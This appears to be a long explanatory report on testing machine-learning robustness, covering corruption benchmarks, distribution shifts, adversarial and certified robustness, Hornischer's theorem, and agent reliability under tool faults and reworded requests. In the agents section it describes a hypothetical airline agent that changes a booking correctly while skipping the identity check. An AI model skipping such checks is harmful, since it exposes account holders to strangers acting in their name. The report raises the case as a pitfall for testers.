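A companion test, ImageNet-P, measures how stable a model's predictions are by counting how often its top answer changes during short sequences in which an image changes very slightly from frame to frame. When the scale of the image changed gradually, ResNet-18 switched its answer between adjacent frames 15.6% of the time. Counting switches doesn't require knowing the right answer.

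### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still report results on ImageNet-C, now usually alongside newer tests. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), a paper on training robust models, reports mCE on the original benchmark, a set of 10 new corruptions, 12 corruptions that account for a scene's depth, and the original 15 corruptions applied to a newer set of photographs.

ImageNet-C also still separates strong models. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced Meta's image model of the same name, compares large pretrained models by adding the same kind of simple classifier to each. Among those trained without labels or with captions only, ImageNet-C scores run from 19.6 for DINOv3 to 40.0 for Franca, where lower is better. Two of the others, PEcore and SigLIP 2, differ by only 0.2 points in accuracy on clean images but score 22.7 and 30.0 on the corrupted ones.

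Such a difference is harder to interpret, because the benchmark was designed to test models on disturbances they had never seen, and developers now train on billions of web images, many of them blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found pictures resembling every category of ImageNet-C corruption in one such collection, LAION-400M. They conclude that a model such as CLIP, which learned from web images and their captions, may do well because the test resembles its training data. In their trials on a simplified ImageNet-C with 16 classes, strong models all scored about equally well. The simplification probably contributed, since the scores in *DINOv3*, on the full 1,000 classes, are well spread out.

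Li and colleagues built a replacement from six distortions that they thought would be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, and another covers it with stickers. When they trained a large model on these distortions, its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on the mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on the stickers, so the images still contained much of the information needed for the task. They also tested 19 people in a laboratory. The best models roughly matched the best people on three distortions and did far better on the other three.

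The scores of nine models trained on web data had a standard deviation of about 27 points on the new test, compared with about 10 on older tests. Some of that spread comes from the design, because Li and colleagues chose distortions that models found hard and tuned the top severity until either people or a standard model could only guess. The test also gives up realism for novelty. That makes sense for studying how models cope with the unexpected, but the packer has no reason to care whether a model handles motion blur because it generalises well or because it was trained on a million blurred photographs.

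*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a model's internal workings, leaves out the highest severity of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object. In its trials with CLIP, only Gaussian noise and shot noise consistently reduced accuracy across versions of the model. An average over all 15 corruptions can therefore mix a few that still consistently reduce accuracy with many that no longer do.

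### New photographs and new hospitals

Artificial corruptions change an image in known ways, but real surroundings also change in ways nobody has programmed, and testing those requires collecting new data. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of very small changes by trying to make a second ImageNet test set just like the first. They collected photographs from the same website and a similar period, hired workers through the same service, and gave them the same instructions. The resulting set of 10,000 new images is known as ImageNetV2.

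Every model did worse on the new test set, usually by 11 to 14 points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues considered three explanations. The first was chance, but with 10,000 images it accounts for only about one point either way. The second was that years of reusing the old test set had led researchers to fit their models too closely to it. That should have hurt the newest models most, but they lost slightly less than older ones. The remaining explanation was that the two sets of images differed. When the team kept only the easiest of its new candidate images, the models recovered their old scores almost exactly.

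The ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line described the relation between old and new accuracy well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 75% on the old set would probably score about 63% on the new one. Later researchers disagree about whether to call this a robustness test. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses ImageNetV2 as a sample of normal conditions and tests robustness on sketches, sculptures and oddly placed objects instead. By the definition used here, ImageNetV2 is a small distribution shift.

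*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets with larger shifts, drawn from real applications. In each, the test data come from different hospitals, cameras, countries, years or users than most of the training data, or the score depends on the worst-served group. In one, a model trained to find tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals was 93.2% accurate on slides from those hospitals and 70.3% accurate on slides from another.

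A drop like that may occur because the new hospital's slides differ from those the model was trained on, or because they are harder for any model. Where they have enough data, Koh and colleagues separate these causes by training a second model on a mixture that includes the new conditions, then testing both models on the same new data. For satellite images from later years, a model trained only on earlier years scored 32.3% in its worst region, and one trained on the mixture scored 48.6%. Both were tested on the same images, so the 16.3-point gap is due to the shift. For the tumour data, they compare results from familiar and new hospitals, so that 23-point gap could partly reflect a difference in difficulty.

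In the tumour results, scores on the new hospital's slides also varied between repeated training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Two developers who each followed the same recipe once could therefore easily report scores 6 points apart.

Koh and colleagues included in WILDS only datasets in which the shift greatly reduced performance, so the benchmark doesn't show how much a typical shift reduces it. They left out others they examined, including datasets for recognizing objects on the road in different places and for classifying restaurant reviews written by different users, because performance hardly fell. Shifts can also combine. In the satellite data, performance differed between regions only when the images also came from later years, so testing each change separately would have missed the problem.

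### Does robustness to artificial damage carry over?

Corruption tests cost much less than collecting slides from new hospitals, so it would be convenient if they could replace it. The largest early study of this question, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some models were ordinary, some had training or designs meant to make them robust, and some had learned from far more data than ImageNet contains.

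Taori and colleagues first had to remove the effect of general quality. If better models do better everywhere, a high score on shifted data may only mean that the model is good. They therefore used the ordinary models to estimate β(x), the accuracy on shifted data that one would expect from a model with clean accuracy x. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it exceeds that expectation:

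effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − β(clean accuracy)

In the apple plant, suppose ordinary models with 80% clean accuracy usually reach 62% under disturbance, and those with 70% usually reach 50%. Model A has 80% clean accuracy and reaches 60% under disturbance, so its effective robustness is −2 points. Model B has 70% clean accuracy and reaches 58% under disturbance, so its effective robustness is +8 points.

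Many models had substantial effective robustness to artificial corruptions, but this hardly predicted their effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is none. Robustness to deliberate attacks was no better a predictor, with a correlation of −0.05. Special training for robustness gave little or no benefit on most of the natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but this gained at most about two points on ImageNetV2, and one model trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

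A technique can also raise effective robustness without being useful. On a test that takes the worst of several neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist attacks scored 6.7 points higher than expected from their clean accuracy. But their clean accuracy was so much lower that they still scored 8.5 points below the same kind of network without that training. Taori and colleagues call this second comparison relative robustness, and a useful technique has to improve both effective and relative robustness.

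The low correlation is for an average over many corruptions, so a corruption test may still predict performance under the particular condition it imitates. Koh and colleagues cite evidence that training with artificial blur helps on photographs that really are blurred. Taori and colleagues found that training with artificially altered images gave a gain of 11.2 points on one natural test, made of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. The packer can therefore reasonably use simulated blur to learn about real blur, but a good average over 15 corruptions is little evidence about a new orchard or a new variety of apple.

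Large pretrained models have since improved a great deal on natural shifts, but a model can still be strong on one kind of robustness and weaker on the other, as some results from *DINOv3* show. ObjectNet, in the fourth column, contains household objects photographed from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNetV2 accuracy | ObjectNet accuracy | ImageNet-C score (lower is better) |
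|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | 89.3% | 81.6% | 80.2% | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 81.6% | 78.6% | 30.0 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 79.0% | 19.6 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 79.5% | 66.4% | 24.1 |

SigLIP 2 is less robust than DINOv2 to artificial corruptions but scores 12 points higher on ObjectNet, so anyone choosing between them on ImageNet-C alone would pick the wrong model for oddly placed objects. Li and colleagues' explanation for corruptions may also apply to natural shifts, since they cite work showing that web collections already contain many images in the styles of some of these tests. That would fit Taori and colleagues' finding that varied data helps, because varied data is more likely to include the test conditions.

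Models that answer questions about images may follow a different pattern again. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark of 14 corruptions in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated, which makes accuracy on clean inputs a poor guide to how such models behave under disturbance.

### Choosing what to compare with

Effective robustness depends on the baseline, which is least certain for the best models because few others are as accurate. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted in 2019 predicts 78.9% on ImageNetV2 for PEcore. The model gets 81.6%, so its effective robustness is 2.7 points. Taori and colleagues use a curve that flattens towards 100%. A similar curve through two of the 2019 models, AlexNet and the best one, predicts about 81.0%, which reduces PEcore's effective robustness to 0.6 points. Both baselines fit the older models well.

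The choice of AlexNet as the reference model in the mCE can change how models rank, because the reference determines how much each corruption counts in the average. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any reference will do, which is true for a single corruption, since dividing every model's errors by the same number can't change their order. For several corruptions, suppose model C has error rates of 20% in fog and 40% in noise, and model D has 30% and 28%. If the reference model has 40% and 80%, C scores 50 and D scores 55, so C is better. If the reference gets everything wrong, which Hendrycks and Dietterich also allow, C scores 30 and D scores 29, so D is better.

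The problem is most visible in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026), which studies models that predict where road users will go next. It splits about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes in three ways, each time keeping one kind of scene out of training: scenes with many irrelevant road users, scenes with a high risk of accidents, or scenes on unusual road layouts. It then computes two scores. Quality compares a model's error with that of a naive model that knows only a vehicle's past movement. Stability compares the model's error with its own error when the scenes are split at random. Both scores are ratios with the model's error in the denominator, so a score above 1 means its error is lower than the one it is compared with.

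| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive model | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The figures are averages over the three divisions, and the two rankings are nearly opposite. The naive model is the most stable, although even the best of its six guesses misses the final position by more than 10 metres in ordinary scenes, where Wayformer misses by about 2.3 metres. The unusual layouts were mostly long, straight roads, where a vehicle's past movement predicts its future movement well. The naive model seems robust there because the task became easier. Koh and colleagues avoid this confusion by testing two models on the same data.

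Navarro and colleagues trained each model once per division and attribute all the differences to the shifts, but some may come from variation between training runs. The gap in quality between AutoBot and MTR is small enough for this to matter. They call the choice of reference model an open problem. A rule that every vehicle keeps its current speed and direction would be easy to understand, but it is so weak that the differences between good models would mean little. A naive model that learns from data is a stronger reference, but it is harder to say what beating it means. Until researchers agree on a reference, the safest practice is to publish the raw error rates with the scores, so that readers can make their own comparisons.

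### Measuring without accuracy

All of these measures count right and wrong answers. Carvalho, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* that using accuracy to measure robustness treats it as ordinary generalisation and has no theoretical justification. They propose posterior agreement, a measure based on how closely a model's probabilities for the possible answers agree between the original and the shifted data.

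Accuracy can stay the same even when a disturbance makes a model much less confident. Suppose two models each assign a 95% probability to an apple being bruised, and it is. After dust settles on the lens, the first model assigns 93% and the second only 51%. Both answers are still correct, but the second model is close to switching. One way to measure agreement between a model's predictions before and after the dust is to multiply the two probabilities for each answer and add the products. The first model gets 0.95 × 0.93 + 0.05 × 0.07, or about 0.89, and the second gets about 0.51.

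Carvalho and colleagues report that their measure separates models better than accuracy does, both under attack and when the data come from a new source. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) similarly found that scores based only on a model's answers can hide changes in its reliability when images are damaged.

The measure also doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so the packer could run it every day on unlabelled photographs, whereas measuring accuracy would mean paying someone to cut open apples. But a model that confidently called every apple sound would get a perfect score, so agreement can't replace accuracy, and someone still has to cut open a sample of apples from time to time.

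## Can robustness be guaranteed against the worst disturbance?

A corruption benchmark averages over a sample of disturbances, so a rare disturbance hardly affects the score, however much harm it does. Suppose one in a million possible small changes to a photograph of a bruised apple makes the packer's system pass the apple as sound. A tester who tries 10,000 changes at random has about a 1% chance of finding one that does. This hardly matters for dust, which also falls more or less at random, but a grower who wants to sell bruised apples could search for a harmful change.

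Average and worst-case accuracy can be very different. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public ranking of image classifiers by how well they withstand deliberate attack. The bottom entry, an ordinary network, correctly classifies 94.78% of clean test images, but 0.0% after a program has searched for a tiny harmful change to each image.

### Worst-case loss

To measure the worst case, a tester first decides which changed versions of an input the system should withstand. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, write U(x) for the set of allowed versions of an input x. If y is the correct answer, then for a model h

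worst-case loss on (x, y) = maximum, over all z in U(x), of loss(h(z), y)

The loss on the right is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, so the worst-case loss is 1 if the model gets even one allowed version of the input wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs with a worst-case loss of 0. It can't exceed clean accuracy, because the unchanged input is normally one of the allowed versions.

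In the most popular RobustBench test, every colour value in an image may change by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The images come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 values. Each value has about 17 possible settings, so a single photograph has roughly 10^3,780 allowed versions.

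Even so, the set leaves out most of what happens to images in use. A sticker changes a few pixels by far more than 8 steps, and a slight rotation does the same to pixels along every sharp edge. Ashtiani and colleagues mention rotation, fog and snow as alternatives, but the developer still has to choose the type of disturbance in advance. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025), a later paper by the same researchers, calls this a major drawback because developers can't realistically know which type will occur.

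The size of the set is also somewhat arbitrary, because nobody knows exactly which changes count as "small". Ashtiani and colleagues therefore compare a model's worst-case error for changes of size r with the lowest error achievable for slightly larger changes. Whatever its size, the set must contain only versions of the input that have the same correct answer.

### Searching for the worst case

Testers can't try 10^3,780 versions of an image, so they run programs, called attacks, that search for a harmful one. Some attacks use the model's internal numbers and others use only its outputs. If an attack finds a harmful version, the model has failed on that image, but if it finds none, a better attack might still succeed. The measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper limit on the true figure.

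Researchers have often mistaken the upper limit for the true figure. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, report that most defences proposed without a proof later failed against stronger attacks. RobustBench therefore tests every model with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that almost always gave lower accuracy than the original publications reported. It also accepts results from outside attackers and ranks models by the lowest accuracy anyone has found. For one model, that figure is 7.40%, compared with 18.50% under AutoAttack alone.

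### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training is the most successful defence that doesn't come with a proof of robustness. It adjusts a model to reduce its average worst-case loss on the training examples, rather than its average loss as in ordinary training. For each training image, a program searches for the allowed version on which the current model does worst, and the model then learns from that version. The program has to search again after every adjustment, because the model's weak points change.

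The table below lists the leading results. The two CIFAR rankings use the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model, and the ImageNet ranking uses accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Test | Allowed change per colour value | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 steps | Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 steps | Leader | 93.68% | 73.71% |
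| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 steps | Leader | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4 steps | Leader | 78.80% | 62.12% |

These results were still current in July 2026, but *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 models from the ranking and found that the most recent dated from 2024.

On CIFAR-10, the leader's clean accuracy is only 1.1 points below that of the ordinary network. This gap understates how much accuracy the defence loses, because the leader is a much larger network and trained on 300 million extra synthetic images. Bunzel also compares such models with the best ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 the best ordinary model reaches 99.50%, so the leader makes more than 12 times as many errors on clean images (6.3% against 0.5%). But the models also differ in design, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

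The fairest comparison is between networks of the same design. Bunzel found exact design matches for all 30 ImageNet models, which were on average 8.5 points less accurate on clean images than their ordinary counterparts. The true gap may be larger, because these ordinary networks were trained with an older recipe. For CIFAR, about 60% of the matches were to a similar design rather than the same one. The averages also don't show which images, or which people, the lower accuracy affects.

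Newer adversarially trained models lose less accuracy on clean (unperturbed) images. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of these models rose from 62.6% for those of 2019 to 77.4% for those of 2024. Researchers disagree about whether the remaining loss is unavoidable. Bunzel cites one theoretical analysis that derives the loss from the nature of the problem and another paper arguing that a better definition of robustness could remove it.

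The value of the defence depends on how often attacks occur. If every altered image fools the ordinary models, the CIFAR-10 leader makes fewer errors overall than the ordinary network in the table when an attacker alters more than about 1.5% of the images, and fewer than the best ordinary model when the attacker alters more than about 7%. A fraud detection service may well face that many attacks. The driverless train project judged attacks very unlikely, and on that assumption adversarial training against pixel changes would mostly add errors.

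Developers can apply the same idea to natural disturbances. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes street-sign classifiers trained on especially difficult snowy versions of the images. Their accuracy fell by 20 to 25% from light snow to the heaviest, compared with nearly 40% for classifiers given ordinary training on the same data. This is an improvement, but it does not guarantee how the classifiers will perform in future snow.

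### Certified robustness

A certificate is a proof that no allowed disturbance to an input changes the model's answer, and it replaces the search for a harmful disturbance. Cohen and colleagues distinguish exact methods from conservative ones. Exact methods determine for each input whether a harmful disturbance exists, but in 2019 they worked only for networks of moderate size. Conservative methods scale better because they may fail to certify an input even when no harmful disturbance exists.

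One small network in RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, and attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. The CIFAR-10 leader has no such proof, only an upper limit of 73.71%. But the small network classifies just 44.73% of clean images correctly, which makes it too inaccurate for most purposes.

Randomised smoothing gives certificates for large networks. It treats the network as a black box and works as follows:

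1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every colour value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Let the original network, or base classifier, label each noisy copy.
3. Return the most common label, A. The combination of noise and voting is a new, "smoothed" classifier.
4. From the votes, calculate pA, a cautious low estimate of the probability of label A, and pB, a cautious high estimate for the runner-up.
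5. Calculate the certified radius:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of a bell curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The smoothed classifier returns A for every image whose distance from the original is less than 0.64. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the colour values, where each value runs from 0 to 1.

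The proof rests on the fact that moving the image by some distance moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. If the move is short, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most of the votes for A must survive. Cohen and colleagues work out how many votes A could lose with the least favourable base classifier that fits the original vote. For two classes, such a classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, and after a move of length d the share of A falls to

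Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ)

In the example, the share falls from 90% to 68% after a move of 0.4 and to 50% after a move of 0.64, at which point A is no longer guaranteed a majority. The result cannot be improved without more information about the base classifier, because this least favourable classifier would change its answer just beyond the radius.

In practice the guarantee is statistical, because the votes are a sample. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get label A, the true probability could be below 0.9. Using a lower bound with a 0.1% chance of being wrong reduces pA to about 0.87 and the radius to about 0.55. More copies give a larger radius, but the network has to label each one.

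Adding more noise (a larger σ) can give a larger radius, but it also hides detail in the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 67% clean accuracy with σ = 0.25 and could certify a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the images. With σ = 1, clean accuracy was 44%, and they could certify a correct answer within a radius of 3 for 12% of the images.

### What a radius of 0.64 covers

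A distance of 0.64 is enough to change one colour value by 163 steps out of 255, or 1,000 values by about 5 steps each. The certificate covers all such changes, including the most harmful one.

The certificate covers very little of what weather or lighting does to an image. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet models, has 150,528 colour values. Brightening them all by a single step, which nobody would notice, already moves the image by a distance of 1.5. Fog moves it much further. The classifier may still classify foggy images correctly, but the certificate is no evidence that it will.

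Using a model at a new hospital poses a different problem, because the new X-rays show other patients rather than altered versions of the old images. A developer can calculate a certificate for each new image, but it guarantees only that the model's answer is stable, not that it is correct.

A certificate's reliability also depends on the program that calculates it. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined certifiers for another method, in which the network has a built-in limit on how fast its outputs can change as its input changes. They showed that earlier programs could certify answers that were not robust and that an attacker could exploit this. One cause was a standard approximation that doesn't guarantee a safe result. They wrote a new certifier, with a computer-checked proof that its code meets its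 specification.

### Certificates for more realistic changes

Some recent certificates cover changes closer to those that occur in use. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) calculates guaranteed limits on the outputs of networks that steer cars, for stated ranges of brightness and motion blur. The narrowest brightness range is 80–120% of the original and the widest is 50–150%, and each check took less than a second. The apple packer, who promises lamps at no less than 60% of full brightness, could use a certificate like this if the computed change in brightness is close enough to what a dim lamp does to the image.

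Robustness to brightness changes is easy to certify because a single number describes them. For changes that cannot be described so simply, *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) applies randomised smoothing to the internal settings of an image generator instead of to pixels. The certificate covers only the changes in geometry or content that the generator can produce.

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) derives the allowed changes from the data. For each image, the method finds the 500 most similar images in a collection and works out the main directions in which they differ from one another. It then adds noise mostly along those directions, so the certified region extends far only in directions where similar images vary a lot. In a test of smile recognition on 100 portraits, certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 was 92%,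 compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing.

That comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the same σ doesn't mean the same amount of noise. Niazi and colleagues multiply σ by the variation among similar images, whereas ordinary smoothing adds equal noise to every value. The certificate also assumes that the noise pattern stays the same as for the original image. In use, the system would have only the altered image and might choose a different pattern based on that image's neighbours. If none of the 500 similar images shows fog, the method has no information about what fog looks like.

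In radar imaging, *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) replaces random noise with realistic changes of viewpoint. In experiments, this improved accuracy on both attacked and clean images, but there is no proof of robustness. Certifying a model for a new hospital would require a mathematical description of everything that might differ there, which nobody has.

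### Hornischer's impossibility result

Niazi and colleagues give a slightly larger or smaller lesion on an X-ray as an example of a realistic change. Requiring that such a change never alter the diagnosis seems reasonable, but it would force a classifier to give the same answer for every lesion size. Suppose a classifier answers "ill" for a lesion of 20 millimetres, and its answer must survive every change of a tenth of a millimetre. Then it must also answer "ill" at 19.9 millimetres, at 19.8 and so on, until after 200 steps it must answer "ill" when there is no lesion.

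*Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2025) turns this argument into a theorem. It assumes that realistic inputs are connected, meaning that any realistic input can be gradually turned into any other without passing through an unrealistic one. It also assumes that a behaviour is trustworthy only if it is robust, meaning that if the system shows the behaviour on one input, it also does so on every input within a fixed distance ε. It follows that a trustworthy behaviour must occur on all inputs or on none.

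To prove this, suppose the system shows a trustworthy behaviour on input s but not on input s′. Because the inputs are connected, there is a chain of realistic inputs from s to s′ in which each input is less than ε from the next. The system shows the behaviour on s, so by robustness it also shows it on the next input in the chain, and so on up to s′, which contradicts the assumption.

Hornischer notes that the proof works for any definition of "similar" that links all inputs in this way. For instance, the inputs might be requests to a language model, each nearly synonymous with the next.

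Hornischer accepts that the result is harmless for tasks whose realistic inputs fall into separate clusters, because a robust classifier can give a different answer in each cluster. For example, there may be no realistic halfway point between a photograph of a stop sign and one of a speed limit sign. But many tasks have borderline cases, as with lesions, which come in every size.

### The general theorem

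Hornischer's main theorem drops both the assumption about connected inputs and the fixed distance. It leaves open what "similar" and "trustworthy" mean and assumes only four principles:

- Factivity: if a system shows a behaviour robustly, it shows that behaviour.
- Robustness: if a system shows a trustworthy behaviour, it shows it robustly.
- Countermodels: if a trustworthy behaviour is absent on some input, there is an input on which it is robustly absent. For "classifies the image as a 7", a clearly written 2 would do.
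- Moore-closure: if a behaviour is trustworthy, then so is the fact that nobody can trick the system into it. "Trick" here means that the behaviour is absent on an input but appears on a similar one. (The name comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore's puzzle about sentences such as "it is raining, but I don't know it".)

Each of the four principles looks reasonable, but together they imply that if trustworthy behaviour occurs on one input similar to s, it occurs on all inputs similar to s. To see why, suppose the system doesn't answer "ill" on some X-ray but does on a similar one, so it can be tricked on the first. By Moore-closure, being impossible to trick is itself trustworthy, and this property is absent on the first X-ray. By Countermodels, there must then be an X-ray on which it is *robustly* absent. On that X-ray and all similar ones, the system doesn't answer "ill", yet someone can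 trick it. But tricking it requires a similar X-ray on which it does answer "ill", and there are none. The four principles therefore rule out tricking. So if any similar X-ray gets the answer "ill", this one does too, and by Robustness so do all the others similar to it.

The argument adapts Fitch's paradox, the result in the theory of knowledge that if every truth can be known, then every truth is already known.

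### Ways out

Since the four principles lead to an absurd result for most tasks, at least one must be rejected, and which one depends on the definition of robustness. If the definition uses the same distance ε for all inputs, all four hold. Hornischer concludes that this definition is too strong for all but the simplest tasks. That seems right, because the correct answer itself changes somewhere between a scan with a large lesion and a scan with none, so even a perfect radiologist would fail the requirement.

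Alternatively, the distance can depend on the input. A 20-millimetre lesion might have a wide margin and a borderline one a very narrow margin. This allows behaviour with a boundary, but the Countermodels principle fails because no input sits on the boundary with all its neighbours.

Hornischer considers this definition too weak. A typical network computes a score that varies smoothly with the image and answers "stop sign" if the score is above, say, 0.9. Even if the score is 0.9001, any small enough change to the image leaves it above 0.9, so every such network counts as robust, however badly it was trained. Requiring a minimum margin would exclude these cases but bring back the first definition. Hornischer suggests measuring similarity as people perceive it instead of by pixel values, though nobody has yet worked out how.

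Under the third option, which is probabilistic, a behaviour is robust on an input if its probability on randomly drawn similar inputs is above some threshold, such as 0.7. This option can also allow boundaries if we drop Countermodels. Hornischer calls it a promising compromise but doesn't regard the matter as settled. One difficulty is that two behaviours can each pass the threshold while their combination fails. If a classifier answers "ill" on 75% of similar X-rays and "urgent" on 75%, it may give both answers on only 50%.

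Randomised smoothing already uses a probability of this kind, since pA is the chance of answer A on randomly altered copies of the input. It doesn't conflict with the theorem because it gives each input its own radius. With two classes and σ = 0.5, a pA of 0.7 gives a radius of 0.26. If pA were at least 0.7 for every realistic X-ray, and those X-rays were connected, the classifier would have to give them all the same answer. For it to give both answers across connected X-rays, the certified radius must fall to zero somewhere between "ill" and "healthy".

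Suppose the system gives an answer only if its certified radius is at least R, and otherwise answers "unsure" and refers the X-ray to a doctor. At some lesion size it will still stop answering "ill". But apart from sampling error, no pixel change smaller than 2R can turn a firm "ill" into a firm "healthy", or the reverse. If one could, the image halfway between the original and the altered X-ray would lie within both certified regions and would need two different answers. The drawback is the number of referrals. Based on the ImageNet figures for a radius of 0.5, a person might have to look at up to half of the images.

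## How are AI agents and robots tested when their surroundings change?

A classifier's work ends when it labels an image, so a tester can disturb the image and check the label. Agents and robots take many actions in a row, and each action affects what they face next. For example, an agent that changes a traveller's flight may need to find the account, search for seats, work out the fare difference and update a database, and a mistake at any step can spoil all the later ones.

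A small drop in an agent's reliability at each step can greatly reduce the number of tasks it finishes. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, each step has a 99% chance of going right, and the agent can't undo its mistakes. It will finish 61% of its tasks (0.99^50). If a disturbance lowers the chance per step to 98%, it will finish only 36%. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so a realistic test has to give them the chance to recover.

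The surroundings may also change partway through a task, for instance if the last free seat sells between the search and the booking, so the tester has to choose when each disturbance starts.

An agent can also get the right result in an unsafe way. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has given a booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so no harm results, but a stranger who guessed the reference could have changed the booking the same way. A test that compares only the final database with the correct one would count this as a success.

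### Three disturbances for language-model agents

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They studied only ordinary variation and accidental faults, not deliberate attacks.

The tasks came from two existing benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The team used 165 GAIA questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. In the τ-bench tasks, the agent handles customer service for an airline, talking to a simulated customer and changing records in a database. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24.

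Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The team then disturbed the tasks in three ways.

| Test | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | Each call to a tool has a 20% chance of triggering a fault | A web search times out |
| Changed interface | Data and tools have a new format but the same content | "14:00:00" becomes "2:00 PM", and the field "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber" |
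| Reworded instructions | The request reads as if a hurried person had typed it | "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" |

For the third test, the language model GPT-4o was instructed to write five versions of each request, using typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments but keeping all the information. The score for each test is the agent's accuracy under disturbance divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent's overall robustness is the average of its three scores.

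### Near-perfect scores, except for rewording

Most agents scored close to 1 for tool faults and changed interfaces, but scores were lower for rewording. The averages and counts below are based on the scores for all 15 agents in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the team publishes its results online.

| Test | Lowest score | Average | Highest score | Agents scoring 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
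| Tool faults | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Changed interface | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Reworded instructions | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0 |

In the tracker's table, the gap between the best and worst agents is about the same for all three tests, although Rabanser and colleagues stress how much the models differ in their sensitivity to rewording. Rewording stands out because it lowers every agent's accuracy to some extent. Even the four most accurate agents, which complete 75% to 80% of tasks, score between 0.84 and 0.90 for rewording, while the top score of 0.96 belongs to an agent that completes only about half.

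The differences between models are clearer on GAIA alone, where rewording sharply reduced the accuracy of several models. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost very little accuracy. The team's explanation is that a customer's request leads to one of a few database actions however the customer phrases it. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start an entirely different web search, and the misunderstanding grows with each step.

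The high scores for tool faults may be partly due to an easy test. In its published outline, the test program retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error, and these retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the real program works the same way, the agent sees an error in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). In a task with ten calls, about four in five runs would then contain no visible fault.

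Most of the faults are also easy to recognise. Nine in ten are explicit failures, such as a timeout or a server error, and the rest are incomplete, malformed or empty responses. None is a normal-looking answer with a wrong value, such as an outdated fare. The team accepts that its interface changes were limited too. For example, it did not try new versions of a service or reorganised databases.

The 50-step calculation suggests that disturbances should harm performance more on longer tasks. GAIA's easiest questions take one or two steps and its hardest take six or more, but scores for faults and changed interfaces hardly depended on difficulty. Perhaps the agents recovered well or encountered too few faults for the losses to build up.

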